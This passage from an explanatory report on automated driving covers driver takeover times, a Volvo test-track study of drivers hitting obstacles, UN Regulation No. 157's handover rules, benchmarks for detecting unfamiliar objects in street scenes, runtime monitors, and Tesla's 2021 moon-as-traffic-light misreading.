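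*'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), from the University of Southampton, reported that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and about 800 metres in the longest. Drivers who were reading a newspaper were slower and varied more. Nobody had told the drivers to hurry, so the slowest times are not a measure of how quickly they could have responded. Even so, the results show that a system designed for the average driver will hand over too late for some people, and the two researchers urged designers to plan for the whole range.

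*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The 520 average take-over times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so participants had little reason to rush.

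Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.3 seconds to takeover time. Drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment were one second faster, so studies with repeated trials underestimate how long drivers would take at their first real request. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, although only a few studies had compared them. Age had no consistent effect.

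To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a model in which each factor multiplies the take-over time:

T = T₀ · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is 1 if a factor is present and 0 otherwise. T₀ is 2.15 seconds, the estimate for an urgent situation in which a Level 3 car sounds an alert, the driver is looking at a fixed screen, and there is no other traffic to consider. β is 0.231 for a handheld device and 0.182 for nearby traffic. With both, the estimate is 2.15 × e^0.413, or about 3.3 seconds.

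Crashes depend on the slowest responses, so averages like these can make a ten-second warning look more generous than it is. Suppose take-over times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow the lopsided log-normal distribution that often fits reaction times. About one driver in 370 would then need more than ten seconds. A fleet that issues 100,000 requests a day would have roughly 270 late responses among them.

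The slowest drivers could take longer than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published averages leave out people who never reacted, and that only five of the experiments took place in real cars. They warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Take-over time ends when the driver acts, even if the action is wrong. A driver might grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is overtaking on the left. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, a simulator study of how well people drive after a handover, reports that earlier research found drivers can stabilise a car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but tactical decisions benefit from more time. Stabilising means keeping the car in its lane at a steady speed. Tactical decisions, such as whether to brake or change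 lanes, require knowing what the surrounding vehicles are doing.

A short take-over time can be a bad sign. People often take over quickly because the situation has become urgent, and Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which fast responses came with severe braking or steering. When people have longer, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking control. Designing only for a shorter take-over time might therefore encourage people to act before they understand the road.

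Even so, all these drivers knew from a signal that they had to act, whereas a Level 2 driver has to realize this without one.

### Drivers who watched themselves hit an obstacle

The clearest evidence on unprompted intervention comes from a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each was asked to supervise a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes while it steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. At the end, the car in front steered around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

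In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. More than a third looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The test car braked by itself, so nobody hit anything.

For the second experiment, the researchers removed the automatic braking. They gave 16 new participants a two-page manual that made the driver responsible for safety, and a warning message appeared whenever someone looked away for too long. Glances away lasting more than eight seconds no longer occurred. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five drove into the garbage bag.

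In the third experiment, sixty participants received half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver had to brake or steer around them. Half of the participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen participants hit the obstacle, including nine from the hands-on group.

Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed video of all 76 drives and found that all but one driver had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so inattention in the final seconds does not explain the crashes. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, at 206 metres, but the leading car then hid it again until about three seconds before impact. Of the drivers who crashed, a third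 never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Most of them had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One participant who had been about to steer explained, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. All 21 were among the 46 people with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. However, participants gave these ratings after the event, so hitting or avoiding the obstacle may have influenced their answers.

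Victor and colleagues connect the result to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The better a system performs, the less often people need to step in, and the less practice they have when it fails. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced the participants more than what they had learned in class.

The 28 percent crash rate may not apply directly to public roads. The participants knew they were in a study, with two test leaders in the car and no other traffic, and some reasoned that hitting the object would probably be harmless. With only 76 people, the statistical margin alone runs from about 19 to 39 percent. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from keeping hands on the wheel, which might help more when a car suddenly steers the wrong way. Even without an exact crash rate, the experiment refutes the common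 assumption that drivers will intervene if their eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel. Manufacturers monitor eyes and hands because those are measurable, but neither shows whether a driver believes it is time to act.

### When no request comes

A silent failure puts the driver in the same position as these participants, because the car continues as if nothing were wrong. Pipkorn and colleagues use "silent failure" only for a system that is not working as intended, and call the undetected bag a declared limitation. The two look the same to the driver, since neither produces a warning.

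Drivers also have some reason to wait for the car to respond, because a car that has missed an obstacle at first behaves the same as one that has recognised it. Suppose a car at 70 km/h normally brakes for an obstacle at a comfortable 3 m/s². It then needs 63 metres to stop, so the driver cannot tell from its behaviour before that point whether it has recognised the obstacle. Braking hard at 7 m/s² takes 27 metres, which leaves a driver who has waited 36 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to realise that the car has missed the obstacle and press the brake. At 130 km/h the same calculation gives 3.4 seconds. Drivers can gain more time only by distrusting the car before it has done anything wrong, which they are less likely to do when the system is nearly always right.

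A Level 3 driver does not even have those seconds, because they may be watching a film and have no reason to look up without an alert. Likewise, the remote helpers of driverless cars can respond only if the car sends a request. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that drivers in the garbage-bag scenario would have reacted earlier with a warning, but they did not test one.

Newer studies have similar findings. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared the two in a simulator, in daylight and after dark. Most people driving manually acted before a hazard became urgent. With hands-off Level 2 automation, participants made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision, even though they were supposed to be supervising the car.

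*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested takeovers in real vehicles, using scenarios based on actual crashes. One crash happened at 11 p.m. in December 2022 on a straight, well-lit urban expressway. A car with Level 2 assistance approached a construction zone marked with cones and signs, braked and steered only at the last moment, and hit a works vehicle. The car had not warned the driver or requested a takeover. Late warnings were a related problem in Tesla and Xiaomi cars between 2024 and 2026. The study attributes the 2022 crash partly to the driver's overreliance on the system.

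### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

While researchers were measuring how long drivers need to take over, governments had to choose how long to give them, and did so in UN Regulation No. 157, the first international rules for approving a Level 3 system. The rules date from June 2020 and took effect on 22 January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

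Before the system can start, the driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and available to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the car to confirm availability from at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand at most 15 seconds later.

The regulation divides the reasons for a transition demand into planned and unplanned events. A planned event is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. An unplanned event is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". Examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the demand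 as soon as it detects an unplanned event, and the procedure after the demand is the same for both types.

| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, stops films and other activities on its built-in screens, and keeps driving, more slowly if necessary |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensifies the warning and adds a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
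| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it manually |

The driver can end this sequence at any time by taking control, for example by holding the wheel while the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead counts as attentive. Nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle in Sweden would have passed this test.

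There are two main exceptions to the ten seconds. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power or a burst tyre, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once. And if a collision is so close that only braking at 5 m/s² or more could prevent it, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver, using its full braking power if necessary.

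These rules deal thoroughly with a driver who fails to respond, but they are weaker on a system that fails to notice it must hand over. The regulation requires the system to "recognise all situations" in which it must hand over, and to check continuously for failures and monitor the range of its sensors. Like other checks for known faults, these would not detect an error in which the camera works but the software misreads the road. The category of unplanned events does not cover such errors, because it consists of events that engineers expect to happen at some point.

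### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records, and it took effect in January 2023. Above 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in fast traffic. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than twice as far as at 60 km/h during the ten seconds allowed for takeover, which the amendment left unchanged.

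| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The total is manageable for a planned event. A digital map can identify an exit several kilometres ahead, and the system must request a takeover at least 524 metres before the exit.

An object in the lane is different because the car has to detect it first. The regulation ties each system's maximum speed to its forward detection range, and the car must be able to stop for a blocked lane at any operating speed. With half a second of delay and braking at 5 m/s², stopping from 130 km/h takes about 148 metres. A car with exactly that detection range would reach an obstacle 4.1 seconds after detecting it if it kept its speed. To give the driver the full ten seconds, it would have to detect the obstacle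 from 361 metres away.

Recognising an unfamiliar object is also harder than receiving an echo from it. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, its revised software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres. A car at 130 km/h would cover that distance in 2.4 seconds, and to stop within it would have to brake at 7.4 m/s² with no delay. The 88-metre figure comes from an older system on a city street at night, so a newer motorway system should do better, but it would need to recognise objects at about four times that distance to leave the driver ten seconds.

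The car therefore has to brake for a sudden obstacle itself, rather than rely on the driver to avoid it within the ten seconds. The driver takes over afterwards. This division is sensible as long as the car detects the obstacle. If it doesn't, it neither brakes nor asks the driver to take over, and at 130 km/h it has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy in the collision as it would at 60 km/h. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it under specified conditions. Above that speed, the system only has to reduce the potential for a collision.

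Manufacturers first introduced Level 3 systems for motorway traffic jams. Honda released a Level 3 version of its Legend saloon in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz followed with the S-Class in Germany in 2022. Traffic jams suit Level 3 because stopping in the lane is less dangerous when the surrounding traffic is slow, but this restriction limits the benefit to drivers, who can look away only at low speeds. Even when a system is approved under the regulation, each country decides what drivers may do while it is on. Great Britain, for example, keeps its own list of self-driving vehicles, which the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) covers alongside the UN rules.

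## 2019 to 2021: detectors for unfamiliar input, and how well they work now

A Level 3 car can prompt its driver to take over only after it has detected a problem. The perception network alone is badly suited to detecting problems because it can only assign input to a fixed list of categories. Researchers have therefore added separate detectors for out-of-distribution input. Most of the basic ideas came from image classification, in which a program labels a whole picture. Between 2019 and 2021, two public benchmarks showed that many of these ideas worked badly on street scenes, and gave developers a common way to measure improvement.

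### Why confidence is a poor guide

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave a leading network a street scene containing a tiger. The network, which had not been trained on images of tigers, labelled the animal a person with high confidence.

One reason is that the softmax function uses only the differences between category scores, so a patch that fits every category badly can receive as high a confidence score as a patch that fits one well.

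The differences can also grow as the input moves away from the training data. Many networks use layers that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In a simplified network of this type, doubling every input value doubles every score. Scores of 4 for "traffic light", 1 for "street lamp" and 0 for "background" become 8, 2 and 0, and the probability of "traffic light" rises from 94 percent to almost 100:

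e⁸ / (e⁸ + e² + e⁰) = 2,981 / 2,989 ≈ 99.7 percent

The network's confidence has gone up without any new evidence about the object. Real networks contain other components that weaken this effect, but Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks of this general type can produce almost complete confidence for inputs extremely far from anything in their training data.

### Ways to score unfamiliarity

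A detector reduces each input x to a single number and raises an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold. The simplest number comes from the softmax itself. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline for other methods to beat:

S(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

A patch with a top probability of 94 percent scores 0.06, and one with a top probability of 40 percent scores 0.60. This maximum softmax method needs no retraining and almost no computing time. It works when an unfamiliar object makes the network split its probability between categories, but the tiger did not have that effect.

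The energy score uses the raw scores z before the softmax removes their overall level:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.1, while scores of −6, −9 and −10 give 5.9. High energy indicates unfamiliar input, so this method separates two patches that look identical after the softmax. However, it does not correct for growing scores. If the first patch's scores double to 8, 2 and 0, its energy falls to −8.0 and it looks more familiar.

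Another approach is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Let p̄ be the average of their probabilities, M the number of networks, and H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ the entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more categories. The disagreement is

D(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Suppose one network gives "street lamp" 90 percent and another gives "traffic light" 90 percent. Their average is 50:50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.33, so D is about 0.37. If both networks give 50:50, perhaps because the image is blurred, D is zero because their outputs are the same. Running several networks takes more computing power. A less demanding version runs one network repeatedly and switches off random parts of it each time. In either version, networks trained on the same pictures can make the same mistake, which keeps D low.

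Distance methods look inside the network. Before it scores the categories, the network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features z lie from the average μₖ of the nearest known category:

d²(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The matrix C describes how much the features normally vary. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the total if the feature usually varies by 1, but only 1 if it usually varies by 3. The method can catch an object with an unusual combination of features even when the network is confident, but it also reacts to harmless novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Its network may become very uncertain under a black ceiling, although the colour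 is irrelevant to the task.

Reconstruction methods use a second network, often an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds it. If x̂ is the rebuilt image and N the number of pixels, the error is

R(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An autoencoder trained only on ordinary streets should reconstruct asphalt well and a sofa badly, so a large reconstruction error can indicate an unfamiliar object. But the error can also be large for a harmless patch of leaves and small for a grey box that resembles the road.

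Developers can also show the network examples of unfamiliar objects during training. In the maximised-entropy method, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over all categories when shown objects from an unrelated image collection. However, it may learn to detect only those particular objects rather than unfamiliar ones in general.

### A map of the road

A car needs to locate an unfamiliar object, since a strange sculpture matters in the lane and hardly at all on the pavement. Segmentation networks assign a category to every pixel, so any of these scores can also produce a value for every pixel. For maximum softmax, the anomaly score at position (i, j) is

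S(i, j) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(i, j)

The result is a heat map in which unfamiliar areas should stand out, but such maps are noisy, partly because uncertainty is also high along the edges of ordinary objects. Newer methods therefore assess whole regions. One of them, RbA (2023), marks a region as unknown if it fits none of the known categories.

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) combines the two approaches. It picks out suspicious patches with the maximum softmax map, and a small additional branch of the network then examines them together with their surroundings. Its training also includes ordinary street objects moved onto the road, because most detectors tend to miss familiar objects that are out of place. The system takes 0.07 seconds per image on a fast graphics card, compared with 0.18 to 0.37 seconds for four older systems on other hardware. At 130 km/h, a car covers 2.6 metres in the shortest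 of these times and 13 metres in the longest. LARAD's errors include marking a carriage and some distant mountains as anomalies, because nothing like them had appeared in training.

### Three sets of test images

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset devoted to small hazards and lost cargo. The researchers, most of whom worked at Daimler, recorded 112 stereo video sequences in 13 street settings with 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football. They marked the obstacles and the free road in every tenth frame, a total of 2,104 frames, and measured detection by pixel and by object. Nine objects in the test sequences do not appear in the training sequences.

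Their own detector used no categories. For each small patch of the stereo images I, it compared how well a flat surface and an upright one explained the data:

ln p(I | upright) − ln p(I | flat) > ln γ

If the difference exceeded the threshold ln γ, the detector classified the patch as an obstacle. It found objects only 5 cm high at 20 metres with few false alarms. At 50 km/h that is just enough distance to stop, since braking at 7 m/s² takes 14 metres. At 130 km/h the car would reach the object in just over half a second. Geometry can reveal an obstacle that no network recognises, but it does not help when a traffic light is misread.

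Fishyscapes starts from Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street scenes from European cities. For the Static part, Blum and colleagues pasted objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes into 1,000 hidden test images and added artificial fog to some of them. Another part contains 275 real test images from Lost and Found. The researchers left out sequences where the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because a network trained on Cityscapes already has categories for people and bicycles. A third part, Web, received new objects from the internet every three months. Participants submitted programs and never saw the test images, which made it harder to tune a detector to particular objects.

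The main score is average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unfamiliar object, and recall is the share of unfamiliar pixels that the detector flags. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100, while random guessing scores about the percentage of unfamiliar pixels in the images, which is 0.3 for the Lost and Found part. The benchmark also reports the false positive rate at 95 percent detection, which is the share of ordinary pixels flagged by mistake once the threshold has been lowered until the detector finds 95 percent of the unfamiliar pixels.

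One method, which estimates how common a combination of features is, scored 78.9 on the Web images of March 2019 but only 41.9 on those of June. Between those dates, Blum and colleagues changed how they blended the pasted objects into the scenes, adding blur and glare. Part of the March score may therefore have come from detecting traces of the pasting.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) used only real photographs and kept the labels private. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web, with 26 types of unfamiliar object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 types of object on the road ahead, including stuffed toys and tree stumps. Scoring in this track covers only the road area. The main comparison excludes another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather because they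 differ so much from the training data.

They also addressed a problem with counting pixels. A cow close to the camera can cover thousands of times as many pixels as a brick 50 metres away, so a detector can score well while missing every brick. Their additional score treats each connected region as one item, whatever its size:

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of real regions that the detector covers well enough, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of false regions it reports. The best method in the first comparison was maximised entropy. When the researchers required the detector's output to overlap with roughly half of each obstacle, this method found 211 of the 388 obstacles, missed 177 and reported 158 false ones. Its F₁ was therefore 422 / 757, or 56 percent. Its average precision, measured by pixel, was 85 percent.

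### Scores then and now

The table shows average precision, then the false positive rate at 95 percent detection, both in percent. The early figures come from the first published comparisons on each benchmark, and the recent ones are among the best that Mu and colleagues list for 2025 and 2026.

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Highest early precision | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found | 1.8 / 44.8 | 34.3 / 47.4 (2019) | 93.6 / 0.5 (PixOOD, 2026) |
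| Fishyscapes, Static | 12.9 / 39.8 | 62.1 / 17.4 (2019) | 98.0 / 0.04 (LARAD, 2026) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 28.0 / 72.0 | 85.5 / 15.0 (2021) | 96.6 / 2.5 (LARAD, 2026) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 15.7 / 16.6 | 85.1 / 0.8 (2021) | 94.5 / 0.05 (OoDDINO, 2025) |

Maximum softmax scored poorly in every test, but some more elaborate methods did worse. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, an ensemble scored 17.7 for anomalies and only 1.1 for obstacles. Other methods improved detection but made the network less accurate on ordinary categories. In the Fishyscapes tests, that accuracy fell from 80.3 to 73.8 in a version of the network that measured disagreement between repeated runs.

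Detectors have improved greatly since then, but the Fishyscapes rows don't show exactly how much. The 2019 scores come from the hidden images, while the recent ones probably come from the smaller set with published labels, since Mu and colleagues list Fishyscapes among their public benchmarks. On the Lost and Found part, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 93.1 for its own method, almost the same as PixOOD's. The comparison is fairer for SegmentMeIfYouCan, because its labels are still private. On obstacles, the 2024 method MultiShiftSeg scores 95.3, still slightly ahead of OoDDINO.

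No detector scores highest on every benchmark. PixOOD scores 93.6 on Lost and Found but 68.9 on the anomaly track, where its false positive rate is 54 percent. LARAD has the highest score on the anomaly track but only 77.8 on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute that lower score to the many very small, isolated obstacles in Lost and Found. A detector chosen for its rank on one benchmark could easily perform poorly on different roads.

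Detectors also look less accurate when results are counted by region instead of by pixel. Mask2Anomaly, a method from 2023, has an average precision of 93.3 by pixel on the obstacle track, but its F₁ by region is 69.8, according to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026). The newer system in that paper scores between about 49 and 73 by region.

Even a tiny false positive rate can matter. If the road fills 39 percent of a two-megapixel image, a rate of 0.07 percent means that about 550 road pixels are wrongly flagged as obstacles. Some will lie along the edges of real obstacles, but they could also form ten small false obstacles. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a detector for use on real roads, and that its images are far from covering every type of anomaly.

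### One correct alarm in 5,000

Every image on the anomaly track contains an unfamiliar object, and these objects fill about 14 percent of the pixels. Real driving is very different. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is correct is

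P = 0.95 × 0.00001 / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00019

That is roughly one alarm in 5,000. A car that checks one scene per second would encounter an unfamiliar scene about every 28 hours and raise about 5,000 false alarms in that time, or about three a minute. No driver would tolerate that, and no remote assistance centre could answer so many calls.

Even if the detector's false alarm rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.05 percent, only one alarm in 54 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could raise no more than about one false alarm in 105,000 ordinary scenes. The benchmarks report rates per pixel, which don't show whether a detector achieves this, because a single false region is enough to cause an alarm for the whole scene.

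### Waiting for more evidence

One remedy is to combine evidence from several moments. The calculation is easiest with the logarithm of the odds, because each observation then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Before any alarm, the log odds that a scene is unfamiliar are ln(1/100,000), or −11.5. Each alarm adds ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, and each check without an alarm subtracts the same amount. Four alarms in a row bring the total just above zero, so the scene is slightly more likely to be unfamiliar than not.

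This assumes that false alarms are independent, which is rarely true of consecutive video frames. A shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will usually still be there in the next. If a false alarm has an 80 percent chance of repeating in the next frame, four in a row occur in 0.05 × 0.8³, or 2.6 percent, of ordinary scenes. Requiring four frames then helps very little, because only about one four-frame alarm in 3,100 is correct.

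Spacing the checks further apart makes them more independent because the car sees the object from different distances and angles, but it also takes longer. Four checks half a second apart take 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 54 metres. The Uber vehicle in Tempe similarly lost time when its software suppressed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Hodge and colleagues describe a method that calculates several predictions over a sliding window of recent data and combines them in one statistical test. They also note that monitors have to work over different timescales. A sudden lighting failure needs a fast reaction, while a gradual change in the surroundings may show up only in weeks of operating data. More complex detectors tend to be slower, and very few studies report running times. Fewer still report the worst-case time, which engineers need to know to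 make sure the car can brake in time.

### Responding by degrees

The car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, it might ease off the accelerator and check the area with lidar or radar. If the alarm persists, it could slow further and issue a transition demand. It would perform a minimal risk manoeuvre only if nobody takes over.

As with braking decisions, the less harm a needless response does, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it. If only one alarm in about 5,300 is correct, responding is justified only when ignoring a real danger would be about 5,300 times as harmful as responding needlessly. Easing off the accelerator on an empty motorway may meet that condition, but emergency braking in dense traffic almost certainly does not.

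Gentle responses also take time. Slowing from 130 to 110 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds, during which the car covers 93 metres. Its stopping distance at 5 m/s² then falls from 130 to 93 metres. This helps if the object is 300 metres away, but not if it is 80 metres away. With three false alarms a minute, the car would also spend much of its time slowing down. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system and make its operators distrust it, which could lead them to ignore the rare correct alarm.

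### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Failure prediction methods estimate whether the system is about to make a mistake, regardless of whether the input is new, because a network may handle its first snowy street correctly and then misread an ordinary junction.

SelfOracle (2020), by Andrea Stocco and colleagues, monitors a self-driving car in a simulator. The researchers trained an autoencoder on images from normal driving and fitted a probability distribution to its reconstruction errors, so they could choose a threshold for a given rate of false alarms. They then changed the driving conditions, recorded when the car crashed or left the road, and judged SelfOracle's novelty score by how well it predicted those failures. The method is likely to miss failures in scenes that look ordinary, and a simulator contains far less harmless variety than a real road.

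Researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich trained a network to predict disengagements some seconds before they happened. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving during a test drive and a person takes over. The network was trained to distinguish recordings of the seconds before each disengagement from recordings of uneventful driving. It needed no access to the driving software's internal calculations.

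Even a few seconds' notice would be valuable to a Level 3 driver who would otherwise get no warning, although UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows ten seconds. The base-rate problem is milder here, because disengagements on test drives are more common than truly unfamiliar scenes. Suppose one five-second stretch in 1,000 leads to a disengagement, or about one disengagement every 80 minutes. If a monitor caught 90 percent of these and raised a false alarm in 10 percent of the other stretches, about one alarm in 110 would be correct.

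The training data are also limited to problems that somebody noticed. If the car misread a sign and the test driver did not intervene, the recording counts as uneventful driving. Some disengagements also reflect a cautious driver more than a failing system. The network can learn to predict when people take over, which is useful, but it has little chance to learn about failures that nobody saw.

### What monitors add to a safety case

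*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides runtime monitors into three types. The first checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the second whether the input resembles the training data, and the third whether the network's internal values or outputs suggest an error. Many methods that researchers call out-of-distribution detection belong to the third type, because they examine the network's own calculations. If such a monitor raises an alarm, engineers cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the image was unusual or the network misinterpreted a normal one.

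The researchers tested all three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with permitted ranges. The second measured brightness, colour saturation, edges and image entropy, and rejected extreme values. Tesla's degradation detection similarly checks whether the cameras can still see well enough. The third compared the network's final scores with those from earlier correct detections. The table gives the results as percentages of all 2,212 computer-generated images.

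| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operational design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the three monitors caught almost as many errors as the sum of their separate results, so they caught mostly different errors. They still missed half the errors and unnecessarily rejected 31 percent of all images. Only about one rejection in four was correct, even though the network failed on one image in five. The same monitors would be far less useful on a road where errors are thousands of times rarer. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle, so better ones should improve these results. However, they conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

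The monitors failed in different ways on images with added noise or blur. With a medium amount of noise, the network made errors on 60 percent of the images. The monitor for unfamiliar input rejected every image, including the 40 percent the network handled correctly. The monitor for network errors caught only a small fraction of the failures, because noise that disturbs the network also disturbs the values this monitor relies on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first and using the network's own values to judge the rest.

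In a safety case, such results can support a limited claim, for example that the monitor detects 95 percent of a defined set of unfamiliar objects with no more than a given number of false alarms per hour. Hodge and colleagues recommend such measurable requirements instead of the vague aim of "a robust OOD detector". They also caution against treating detection accuracy as a measure of safety. The developer has to show what the vehicle does after an alarm and what happens when the monitor fails to raise one.

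Detectors can be useful before a vehicle carries passengers. If a detector flags many images from one type of road, the training data probably lack examples of it. The developer can then collect more data or exclude that type of road from the operational design domain. After release, frequent alarms in a new place can show that an assumption in the safety case no longer holds.

False alarms are much less of a problem in this work because they don't make a vehicle brake. A fleet can store the highest-scoring scenes, and engineers can review them days later and discard the harmless ones. Each hazardous situation they find moves from the unknown hazards in ISO 21448 to the known ones, where the developer can test it. The process still depends on the detector's score, so engineers will probably never see a scene that the network misreads with high confidence and ordinary-looking features.

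## From 2021: the moon taken for a traffic light, and similar confusions

Jordan Nelson's July 2021 video of the moon probably shows a confident misreading of this kind. A yellow disc at the right height fits the category "traffic light" well, so a score for unfamiliar input would probably have stayed low. The disc's behavior as the car moved was the evidence against a traffic light.

### Thirteen traffic lights in 23 seconds

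According to NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021), Nelson had just subscribed to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most extensive driver-assistance package, and went to a four-lane highway in North Carolina to try it. He noticed the car hesitating where it would normally have held its set speed. He looked up and saw a nearly full moon straight ahead, yellower than usual because of wildfire smoke.

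His clip in The Independent's *Tesla autopilot system mistakes moon for traffic light, slowing car down* is 23 seconds long. According to Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021), 13 lights seem to approach and pass one after another on the touchscreen.

Accounts differ on whether the car slowed down. Nelson wrote that it "wanted to keep slowing down", and several outlets reported that it did. Robitzki, in *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*, wrote that it stayed at 64 mph (103 km/h). According to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, when someone asked Nelson why the displayed speed didn't seem to change, he replied that he had felt only a slight hesitation as each light appeared. Both accounts could be right, because a car that slows at 0.5 m/s² for half a second loses about half a mile per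 hour, which a driver might feel but a whole-number display might not show.

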